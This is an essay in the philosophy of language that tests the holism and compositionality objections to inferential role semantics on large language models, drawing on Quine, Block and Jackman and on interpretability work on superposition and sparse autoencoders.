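# Holism and Compositionality Objections to Inferential Role Semantics, Applied to Language Models

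## Inferential role semantics and how a language model works

Inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, is the view in the philosophy of language that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. For decades it has faced two objections, about whether such meanings are stable and whether they combine. Both now bear on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose engineers train a working model on one new fact about cows, say that a certain seaweed in their feed makes them give off less methane. The model now connects seaweed with a farm's emissions, which it did not do before. Most people would say that the model has learned something about cows and that the meaning of "cow" has not changed. But if the meaning of "cow" consists of the inferences it takes part in, and those inferences have changed, it is not easy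 to explain why the meaning has stayed the same.

### Where a word's meaning comes from

Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* starts from the idea that some non-semantic fact about the word "dog" must make it mean dog and not proton. One family of answers appeals to a relation between the word and things in the world. Hume thought the relation depended on a mental image that resembles dogs and does not resemble protons. Behaviourist psychologists attributed it to conditioning, which makes dogs, but not protons, cause people to say "dog". The standard objection to such answers comes from Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet a person can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without contradicting herself, so the two expressions seem to differ in meaning.

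According to inferential role semantics, expressions differ in meaning because they connect differently with other expressions. Someone who has mastered "dog" will, among other things, readily infer "Rover is an animal" from "Rover is a dog". Someone who understands "the Morning Star" will conclude that it rises in the morning. The inferential role of a word or sentence is the set of inferences it takes part in, as premise or conclusion, within one system, such as a speaker or a trained model. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate the idea with "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, so no physical feature seems essential to them. Roughly, a stamp is something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. "Postage stamp" is connected to "payment",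 "letter" and "delivery", so when credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes an inferential role as a pattern of causes and effects. Suppose someone has the sentence "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" in their head. Adding "Felix is a cat" then tends to cause them to add "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to cause them to add "Felix is not a cat". The question whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat". This description doesn't mention what "cat" means, because a theory that is supposed to explain meaning can't presuppose it. Block also thinks that role is only one of two factors in meaning, the other being a relation to the world that determines what a word refers to. On that view, the objections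 to inferential roles threaten only the first factor.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) applies another version of the theory, Robert Brandom's, to language models. Brandom grounds meaning in norms about which inferences speakers are committed or entitled to make. Block's version concerns the inferences a system actually tends to make, which are easier to measure in a machine.

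The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* entry sets out the usual positions on how many of a word's connections to other words count towards its meaning. According to atomism, each word's meaning is independent of every other word's meaning, so "cow" could mean what it does even in a language with no word for milk. Atomists usually explain meaning by a causal relation between word and world. According to molecularism, a word's meaning depends on its links to a limited set of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". According to meaning holism, a change in the meaning of any word changes the meanings of all the others.

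A molecularist who ties meaning to inference has to say which inferences belong to the limited set. Traditionally, this is done with the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates what is true by meaning alone from what is true because of the facts. "Brown cows are animals" would be analytic, and "brown cows are dangerous", if it is true at all, would be synthetic. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Block illustrates the difficulty by comparing a disagreement over whether to infer "dangerous" from "tiger" with a disagreement over whether to infer "animal". It is hard to say whether the second is a different kind of disagreement or only a bigger one. If the distinction can be defended, the puzzle about cows has an easy answer, because the seaweed is plainly a matter of fact. Without the distinction, there is no obvious ground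 for leaving the seaweed out of the meaning of "cow", which is how inferential role semantics tends to lead to holism.

### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write text, the computer picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German word "Trägheit" takes three.

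The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the most widely used design, each layer gives every token a new vector that includes information from other tokens in the text, or only from earlier tokens if the model writes from left to right. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, describe this step, called attention, as a weighted sum in which the network computes how much each token should contribute, in shares that add up to 1, and adds the vectors in those proportions. A word that starts with the same embedding everywhere can therefore end up with different vectors in different sentences, which helps with ambiguous words like "bat". The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the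 vectors at the top of the stack.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights determine how the network turns input into output, and training adjusts them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights, and the largest models have trillions. The activations are the numbers the network produces internally for a particular input, so they change with the input. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Meta trained Llama this way on over 15 trillion tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data, such as questions paired with good answers.

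So the puzzle about cows compares two checkpoints, one from before the fine-tuning and one from after. Typing the fact about seaweed into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, would be different. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

To say how alike two vectors are, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of two numbers, (a, b) and (c, d), the formula is

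(ac + bd) / (√(a² + b²) × √(c² + d²)).

Grindrod and colleagues have a toy table that counts how often some words occur near others. "Dog" occurs 50 times near "paws" and 3 times near "wing", which gives the vector (50, 3). "Cat" gets (48, 2) and "bird" gets (0, 47). For "dog" and "cat" the formula yields 2,406 divided by about 2,406.4, or very nearly 1. For "dog" and "bird" it yields 141 divided by about 2,354, or 0.06. The table also has a column for "bark", with 77 for "dog" and only 4 for "cat", and with that column included the similarity of "dog" and "cat" drops to 0.61. How similar two words come out depends on which other words one measures them against. (The numbers in a modern network's embeddings come from training and seldom stand for counts of anything, but the calculation is the same.)

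### What an inferential role could be in a model

Hartry Field proposed a precise account of inferential role in his 1977 article *Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role*. A sentence's role for a person consists of the probabilities the person would assign to it given each other sentence. In Fodor and Lepore's example, the role of "it's raining" depends on how probable you would find rain if the streets were wet, if the sun were out, and even if elephants had wings. Two sentences A and A* have the same role exactly when P(A | B) = P(A* | B) for every other sentence B, where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. On Block's account, a word's role is whatever it contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

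Field had a person's degrees of belief in mind, but a language model also produces many conditional probabilities. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, times the probability that the text then ends. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) gives the formal definition. Suppose that, after the opening "Rover is a dog, so", a model gives the four words of the continuation "Rover is an animal" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, in order (invented figures). The continuation then has a probability of 0.072, not counting the probability that the text ends there.

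That looks low for such a safe inference. One reason is that people seldom write down something so obvious. Another is that the same thought can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups continuations by meaning and works with the probabilities of the groups. This is sensible for many purposes, but a theory of meaning cannot define roles that way, because sorting continuations by meaning already uses the notion that roles were supposed to explain. It seems better to measure what the model accepts. One can give it "Rover is a dog. Is Rover an animal?" and compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no", much as Jurafsky and Martin judge the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. An inferential role in a model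 is then the model's set of dispositions to accept or produce one sentence given others.

Adding a fact to the prompt doesn't change inferential roles. If a user types in the fact about seaweed, it becomes part of B, the information the probability is conditioned on. The weights had already fixed the probability the model would assign to lower emissions given that fact, so the role stays the same. Fine-tuning does change roles, because it changes the conditional probabilities themselves.

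Some of Block's reservations about Field's account matter less for a language model than for a person. Gilbert Harman, another defender of conceptual roles, calculated that a reasoner who works this way would need about a billion conditional probabilities to handle thirty pieces of evidence, which is implausible for a human. A language model doesn't need to store these probabilities because it can compute any of them from its weights, although a researcher can check only a sample. Block also asks whether a role should include a thinker's regular mistakes, such as the gambler's fallacy, and leaves the question open, but roles measured as dispositions do include them.

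Piantadosi and Hill would also look inside the network, because they take conceptual role to lie in the relations among a system's internal states. Vectors and their similarities then become evidence about roles, but only indirect evidence. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas the inference from "Rover is a dog" to "Rover is an animal" is good and the reverse inference is not. "Dog" and "cat" also have similar vectors, but "Rover is a cat" does not follow from "Rover is a dog."

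Testing the two objections on language models requires assuming that models have inferential roles in this dispositional sense, but not that these roles amount to meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the roles amount to meaning. They are willing to grant that a model uses "and" in line with its logical rules. But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without meaning "and", so in their view the pattern expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something. They think a model's sentences mean nothing, because the model lacks the intentions that would give them a meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different doubt, that the processing inside these models may not resemble what conceptual role theorists had in mind. *Agentic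 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Even if the sceptics are right, one can still ask whether the roles stay the same through training and whether they combine.

The instability objection is that if holism is true, no two systems mean the same thing by any word, and neither does one system at two different times. The compositionality objection is that meanings can't be inferential roles, because the meaning of a phrase is determined by its syntax and the meanings of its parts, while the inferential role of "brown cow" also depends on what one happens to believe about brown cows.

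## The argument from inferential role to meaning holism

The usual argument for meaning holism has three steps:

1. Some of the inferences a word takes part in fix its meaning.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix its meaning from those that don't.
3. So all of its inferences fix its meaning.

If the argument works, the fact about seaweed belongs to the meaning of "cow" just as much as the fact that cows are animals. Holists accept this conclusion, but others treat the argument as a warning. Yen's *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* attributes to Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore the claim that any theory on which a word's meaning depends even partly on other words will collapse into holism. If that claim is right, anyone who finds holism unacceptable has a reason to reject all such theories.

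### Why some inferences have to count

The first step is quite plausible. To take an example from Pelletier's *Holism and Compositionality*, it seems a truism that part of the meaning of "gold" is that gold is a metal. Pelletier, who is critical of holism, also describes how a child learns the word "broccoli". She learns that broccoli is food, that it is shaped differently from asparagus, that both are vegetables, and that Daddy is happy when she eats it. Holists ask why any of these links should drop out of the word's meaning when she grows up. One answer is that the way someone learns a word need not be part of what it means. Two children can learn "broccoli" in very different ways and, it seems, end up with the same word.

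Atomists reject the first step, but they have trouble explaining mistakes. If "cat" means whatever causes people to say "cat", and a fox at dusk sometimes does, then the word seems to mean foxes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempted solutions and reports no consensus on them, even among atomists. Atomism also suits words for things one can point at, such as "cat", better than words like "unless".

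For a language model, the first step can look even easier, because a model trained on text has little to learn from except how words relate to one another. Arai and Tsugawa reject the rival view, that a sentence's meaning consists of the conditions under which it would be true, for language models because it would make their output meaningless, which Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the output is meaningless, so this reason won't persuade them.

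### Quine's case against a line

If some inferences fix a word's meaning, the pressing question, according to *Inferential Role Semantics and Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, is what property an inference must have to do so. The traditional answer is that it must be analytic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that nobody had explained what "analytic" means without circularity.

"No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic, "No unmarried man is married", when we replace "bachelor" with a synonym. So perhaps analytic sentences are the ones that synonyms turn into truths of logic. This definition needs an account of synonymy, and two expressions can differ in meaning even if swapping them leaves ordinary factual sentences true. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are an example, because the same animals have both organs. To tell them apart by swapping, we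 need sentences such as "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart". Quine thought that "necessarily", in the sense required, made sense only to someone who already understood "analytic".

Quine's other argument is that observations test a claim only together with many other assumptions. If a pan of water boils at 95 degrees, we can give up the claim that water boils at 100, but we can also blame the thermometer or the altitude. Quine concluded that we can keep any sentence if we are willing to change enough of the others, and that no sentence is safe from revision. Hilary Putnam's example is the equation of kinetic energy with half the mass times the velocity squared. Physicists before Einstein could have called it a definition, but physicists later gave it up for much the same sort of reasons that people give up factual claims. Defenders of the distinction can reply that the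 physicists changed the meaning of "kinetic energy". Quine's challenge is to say what makes this a change of meaning and not a change of belief. Philosophers have become more hopeful about meeting this challenge in recent decades, but they don't agree that anyone has.

The point about evidence concerns how we confirm sentences, though it is sometimes mistaken for meaning holism itself. Pelletier notes that a conclusion about what sentences mean requires a further premise. The premise usually offered is the logical positivists' doctrine that a sentence's meaning is its method of verification. The argument from inferential role doesn't need that doctrine, and it uses Quine only to support the second step.

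Nothing in a language model's training marks which inferences are analytic either. Training treats a sentence from a dictionary just like one from a newspaper. A researcher can sample any number of the model's dispositions and their probabilities, but a high probability doesn't make an inference analytic. A model may assign as high a probability to Paris being in France as to bachelors being unmarried. She could ask the model which inferences hold by definition, but its answers would be further dispositions, and she would need a reason to treat those as decisive. She could also test which inferences survive further training. That would measure how firmly the model holds on to them, and Quine never denied that people hold on to some sentences more firmly than others. *Holophobia* argues that a weaker distinction, based on what a system treats as if it were analytic, is enough to defeat the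 more radical kinds of holism. Testing which inferences survive further training might at least detect that weaker distinction.

### From "no line" to "all of them"

Even if there is no line, the conclusion doesn't follow. Block (1998) compares the argument with one about baldness. A bald man can have some hairs, and no principled line separates bald men from the rest, but nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Pelletier also likens the reasoning to a slippery slope, in which once we count being a metal as part of the meaning of "gold", we find no place to stop before including that pirates bury it on Caribbean islands.

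The argument becomes valid if we change its second step to the conditional that if some of a word's inferences belong to its meaning, then they all do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* credit this version to Michael Devitt. But the conditional still needs a defense. The lack of a clear line between inferences that belong to the meaning and those that don't is not enough, because the boundary could be vague, or inferences could count to different degrees.

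Block thinks the original argument still contains an insight, though one that doesn't help holists. If only analytic inferences can fix meaning and, as Quine thought, there are no analytic inferences, then no inference fixes the meaning of any word, and the argument's first step is false.

A holist can escape by denying that meaning-fixing inferences have to be analytic. Block does so by appealing to the part of meaning that depends only on what is inside a person. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes seems just like water but is a different chemical. Suppose a woman on Earth and her exact duplicate there both accept "Water contains hydrogen", and her belief is true but her duplicate's is false. Then whatever the two beliefs have in common is neither true nor false, so it can't be true by meaning alone. This may well rescue the first step, but it weakens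 the second. If meaning-fixing inferences needn't be analytic, the failure of the analytic/synthetic distinction no longer shows that no line separates them from other inferences, and the holist can say only that nobody has found one.

### How far a change spreads

Suppose that all of a word's inferences count toward its meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "squirrel" has an inferential connection to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Similar chains connect any two words, and the connection is often shorter, since we also infer, for example, that a squirrel is not a building. A change in the meaning of "Australia" should then change the meaning of every word in the chain, including "squirrel".

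Whether a change in one word's inferential role spreads to other words depends on how one identifies inferences. If one lists them as strings of words, a change in what people infer about koalas and Australia leaves "It is a squirrel, so it is an animal" unchanged. (This ignores inferences in which any other noun would do as well, such as "squirrels" in "Squirrels exist and Kim is a koala, so Kim lives in Australia".) If one identifies inferences by what they mean, the change spreads. A new meaning for "koala" makes the inference from "koala" to "animal" a different inference, which gives "animal" a new meaning, and so on. But an inferential role theorist can't assume meanings here, because she wants roles to explain them. She could instead identify a word's meaning with its position in the whole network of inferences. A change anywhere then makes a different network, and every word has a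 new position.

Field assigns probabilities to sentences as strings, as a language model does. So if one defines roles in a model as he did, a change in one place need not affect every other word, and one has to measure how far it spreads.

Holists also differ in how much they claim. The mildest claim is that meanings depend on one another. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure observed that English "sheep" differs from French "mouton" because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. A stronger claim is that a change to one word changes many others. If English speakers stopped using "mutton", "sheep" might come to cover the meat and "lamb" might shift a little, while "telephone" stayed the same. The strongest claim, the total change thesis, is that a change anywhere changes every meaning. Grindrod and colleagues, who take the name from Peter Pagin, point out that this requires each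 word's meaning to help determine every other's, directly or through other words. Pelletier doubts that changes like the one to "sheep" would stay local, because each group of words has links to further groups, though a link need not pass on every change.

The total change thesis can hold even if only some inferences fix meaning. Imagine a language of a hundred words arranged in a ring, where each word's meaning depends directly only on the meaning of the next, as a molecularist might wish. If every difference in a word's meaning changes the meaning of the word that depends on it, changing one word's meaning changes all hundred. Limiting the set of meaning-fixing inferences therefore doesn't guarantee stable meanings, because stability also depends on whether every difference in what fixes a meaning changes that meaning.

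### Many patterns of use, one meaning

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that meaning could depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. He compares this to a student's final grade, which depends on all of her exams, quizzes and homework. One more point on a quiz usually leaves the grade unchanged, because many sets of scores lead to the same grade. Jackman calls this view moderate holism. Radical holism adds that different beliefs always yield different meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, which Jackman also wrote, argues similarly that even if everything that determines meanings is interconnected, total change follows only if we also assume that every difference in what determines them yields a different meaning. The entry's notes cite papers by Pagin from 1997 and 2006 for more on this reply.

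A reply of this kind needs a plausible function from use to meaning. Jackman's example is the Principle of Charity, on which a word refers to whatever objects make most of the speaker's beliefs true, with more weight on the beliefs she holds most deeply. Because of the weights, a speaker can misapply a word without changing what it refers to. If she calls a salamander a lizard, her word "lizard" need not cover salamanders, because that would make her deeper belief that all lizards are reptiles false.

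The three people in the table below draw different inferences from "It is an elephant". The weights are invented, and I assume that neither elephants nor rhinoceroses are afraid of mice. I give a person's answer its weight if it is correct about the animals in question.

| Inference from "It is an elephant" | Weight | Peter | Mary | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has a trunk" | 4 | yes | yes | no |
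| "It has a horn on its nose" | 4 | no | no | yes |
| "It is bigger than a horse" | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| "It is afraid of mice" | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Total if the word refers to elephants | | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Total if the word refers to rhinoceroses | | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Peter and Mary have different dispositions, but both use the word to refer to elephants, so they can disagree about whether elephants fear mice. Ann uses it to refer to rhinoceroses. Every row counts towards the result, including the one about mice, so the conclusion of the three-step argument is true here. But the total change thesis is false, because Peter and Mary mean the same thing despite their different answers. They would mean different things if we took each person's whole column of answers to be the meaning. The function can also produce a tie. Someone who infers both a trunk and a horn, and otherwise agrees with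 Mary, scores 7 for both elephants and rhinoceroses.

The table is built on assumed referents for "trunk" and "horse". A full calculation would have to choose referents for all words at once, and Putnam argued that many different choices would make the same sentences true. A more basic difficulty is that this function turns meaning into reference, so Frege's problem about "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" arises again. Jackman acknowledges this problem but doesn't try to solve it in the paper. His reply helps theorists who hold only that a word's inferential role determines its meaning, but he grants that it may not help those who identify the meaning with the role, since any change in the role is then a change in the meaning.

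If roles in a language model were exact probabilities, a single training step would almost certainly change nearly every word's role, because it typically shifts nearly every probability a little. We could instead count only whether the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Two checkpoints that give "yes" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 would then both count as accepting the inference. But the new inference about seaweed would still change the role of "cow". To say that the word has kept its meaning, we need a coarser mapping from patterns of inference to meanings, and Block points out that it is hard to say which differences such a mapping should ignore. Sampling more of the model's dispositions won't settle this, because two researchers could agree on every answer that two checkpoints give and still disagree about whether "cow" means the same in both.

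## Distributed representation is not the same as meaning holism

Distributed representation does not show that meanings in a neural network are holistic. A language model stores information about cows in billions of weights, and it uses the same weights for other words, such as "Tuesday" and "mortgage". Inferring from this that the meaning of "cow" depends on the meanings of all those other words confuses a claim about how the network encodes information with claims about causes and content.

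A fire alarm illustrates the difference between distributed representation and meaning holism. In a house with three smoke detectors and a panel of three lamps, the kitchen detector lights lamps 1 and 2, the bedroom detector lights lamps 2 and 3, and the attic detector lights lamps 1 and 3. The representation is distributed because each room's signal uses two lamps and each lamp serves two rooms. A fault in lamp 2 therefore affects the signals for both the kitchen and the bedroom. But lamps 1 and 2 together mean smoke in the kitchen because the kitchen detector is wired to them, and they would still mean that if someone removed the attic detector. Meaning holism is a claim about content, and it is false of this panel even though the rooms share all their lamps.

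### Local and distributed codes

The standard definition of a distributed code comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. A network consists of simple computing units, each with a numerical activation. A representation is local if one unit stands for each thing, and distributed if a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing and each unit helps to represent many things. An inactive pattern doesn't exist anywhere in the network, but the connections between units can re-create it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so a particular memory has no location of its own.

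Hinton and colleagues did not regard this as a rival to semantic networks, the diagrams in which labelled nodes stand for concepts and links stand for relations between them. They thought of it as one way of building such a network out of simple units. Either kind of code can go with either view of meaning:

| | Atomism | Holism |
|---|---|---|
| Local code | A fire panel with one lamp per room, wired to that room's detector | A semantic network with one node per concept, where a node's meaning is its position in the whole network |
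| Distributed code | The fire panel with shared lamps | A language model, if a word's meaning is its position in the model's whole network of inferences |

An atomist who thinks that "cow" has its meaning in a language model because of some causal connection with cows would classify the model's meanings as atomistic rather than holistic, while agreeing with the holist about every weight.

If anything, holism fits more naturally with a local code than with a distributed one. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, compares two theories of concepts. The first, which is close to holism, defines a concept by its relations to other concepts. He thinks the natural way to build this into a network is a local code, with one unit for each concept and connections for the relations. The second treats a concept as a set of features, and he pairs it with a distributed code.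 His own network, which learned facts about two family trees, used both codes. Its input had one unit for each person, and the next layer represented that same person as a pattern over several units.

Inferential role semantics gives a further reason to keep code and content apart. Suppose that one feature of a text activates only the first of two units, giving the vector (1, 0), and another activates only the second, giving (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so that each unit now responds to both features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one can transform a network's word embeddings like this and reverse the change in the weights that follow. The result is a model with different coordinates that behaves identically. It assigns the same probability to every sentence given every other,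 so all its inferential roles are the same. (The trick doesn't work everywhere in a network, because some steps treat each unit separately.)

### Three features in two dimensions

In the rotated code the two features are still at right angles, so a simple calculation can separate them again. A feature here is a property of the input, such as mentioning a dog or being written in French, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so if a network stores three features in two dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap.

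Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three directions at 120 degrees to one another. With invented features, they could be:

- mentions a cow: (0.71, 0.71)
- is written in French: (−0.97, 0.26)
- contains a date: (0.26, −0.97)

All three features involve both units. The dot product of two vectors (a, b) and (c, d) is ac + bd, which is the numerator of the formula for cosine similarity. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5.

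Suppose a text mentions a cow, is in English and contains no date. The activation is then (0.71, 0.71). To read the features, the next layer takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the right answer. If the text mentions a cow and is in French, the activation is the sum of two vectors, and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network detects both features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel out to (0, 0), as if none were. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts.

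The arithmetic is the same whether the first direction represents cows because of a causal connection with cows, a few inferences to "animal" and "milk", or its place in the whole network. The dot product of −0.5 also doesn't show that "cow" and "French" are related in meaning. Their directions overlap because three directions have to fit into a plane, and the directions for three other features would overlap just as much. Fodor and Lepore accuse some philosophers of a similar confusion between neural and semantic spaces.

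Overlap can still affect what a model infers. If the model regularly misses cows in dated French texts, those mistakes are part of the inferential role of "cow", at least if roles are dispositions. But the mistakes are relevant because of the theory of meaning, and they would be just as relevant if a network with a local code made them for some other reason.

The separability of features doesn't imply atomism either. Elhage and colleagues call a network's activations decomposable if they consist of features whose meaning doesn't depend on the value of other features, that is, on how strongly those features are present in a given input. A holist can agree that the "cow" feature means the same whether or not the text is in French, and still think that its meaning depends on what the "French" feature means.

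### Looking for the features of a trained network

Elhage and colleagues found superposition in very small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since proved some of these findings mathematically. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

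In a large language model, nobody knows the features in advance. The most popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. Its training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many directions at once. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find directions that respond to DNA sequences or to legal language, and Anthropic has trained one with over 33 million directions on activations from its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

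It is hard to check how many of a network's real features such a list contains, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in practice, the best type recovered 43% and the other three 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. On real language models, autoencoders with directions fixed at random or kept close to random did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on whether a short description predicts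 when a direction is active. Shi and colleagues add that a more demanding test, of control over one particular computation, distinguishes random directions from trained ones.

Autoencoders also fail in more specific ways. In Google's model Gemma 2, one direction seemed to stand for words that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short" because a direction for that word encoded its first letter instead. This failure, called absorption, happens because training penalizes using two directions more than using one. A longer list of features can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) acknowledges that this makes it uncertain whether researchers are discovering features or creating them.

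Autoencoders can fail even when features are perfectly separable, so these failures don't show that the features are inseparable. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders can mix up features that tend to occur together even when the true directions are exactly at right angles, and Shi and colleagues show that absorption can happen in that case too. The survey also describes a network trained on chess, where autoencoders scored 0.48 on how well they picked out known properties of the board. Probes, simple classifiers trained to detect those properties, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The autoencoders therefore missed much of the information that was accessible in the network. How much of a large language model separates this cleanly is still unknown.

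Even a complete list of features would not settle what content each one has, because a direction that is active for cows may also be active for barns, just as a fox at dusk may cause someone to say "cat". Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that researchers need both to identify the internal states that carry content and to explain what gives them that content.

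### Whether a network stores single beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised a different problem for distributed codes. When we explain what people do, we assume that their beliefs are separate states, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which it was.

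Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network of 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have gills" (false). It also judged "Cats have legs" correctly, though it had not been trained on that sentence. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and its weights differed from the first network's in many places. They could not find a part of either network that stored a single sentence. Every answer depended on many weights, and every weight contributed to many answers, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether the belief that dogs have fur had played a part in a given answer. They did not argue that human memory works like this, but they concluded that if it does, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

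One reply is that the network may store beliefs separately in some way that is hard to see. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence over its memory and still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.

There is some evidence for separable parts, though not for separate beliefs. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, a classifier learned to identify people's professions from a language model's activations, using training data in which gender always matched profession. A person inspected the 67 autoencoder directions that mattered to the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group it had done worst on rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random directions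 made no difference. So we can find out whether the classifier relied on gender, much as we can ask which belief Clouseau relied on. But a direction for gender is more like a concept than a belief. The belief that fish have eggs connects two concepts, and finding a direction for each doesn't show where the network stores the connection. Marks and colleagues also found that the model worked badly without the part of its activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

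Another reply identifies a belief with the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the middle units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people hold beliefs for years, even while asleep, but these patterns last only while the network processes the sentence. Block and Frank Jackson suggested using the disposition to produce the pattern instead, since a disposition lasts. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

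One can also deny that common sense assumes anything about storage. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* draws a comparison with tables and chairs, which don't cease to exist just because a science has no category for middle-sized objects. This makes it harder to conclude that something doesn't exist because a science has no category for it, but it doesn't explain what would make Clouseau's two possible inferences different.

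Ramsey and colleagues' argument is not about meaning holism, though they describe their network's information as "stored holistically". They accept that a belief may presuppose many others. For example, someone who knows nothing about cars or refrigerators can't believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They need to assume only that a person with the right background can gain or lose that one belief. Holism could also be true of a mind that kept each belief on a separate index card, with the meaning of each card depending on all the others. One could still ask which card caused an action.

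Their own network has the opposite combination. They chose the input 11000011 to stand for dogs and 00001111 to stand for fur, and adding a sentence about fish didn't change what those inputs stood for. Their choice determined the content of the inputs, however widely the network spread its information. And since both networks classified "Dogs have fur" as true with quite different weights, networks can store information differently without differing in the inferences they accept.

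### Why shared weights still matter

Distributed storage does make it likely that training on one fact will change other inferences. In the example with three features, suppose a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the two activations. A training step on a text that contains only the cow feature changes that unit's weights along the cow direction. If the step raises the unit's response to cows by 1, it lowers the unit's responses to French and to dates by 0.5 each. The side effect is proportional to the dot product of the two features' directions, so it would be zero for directions at right angles and very small for directions almost at right angles.

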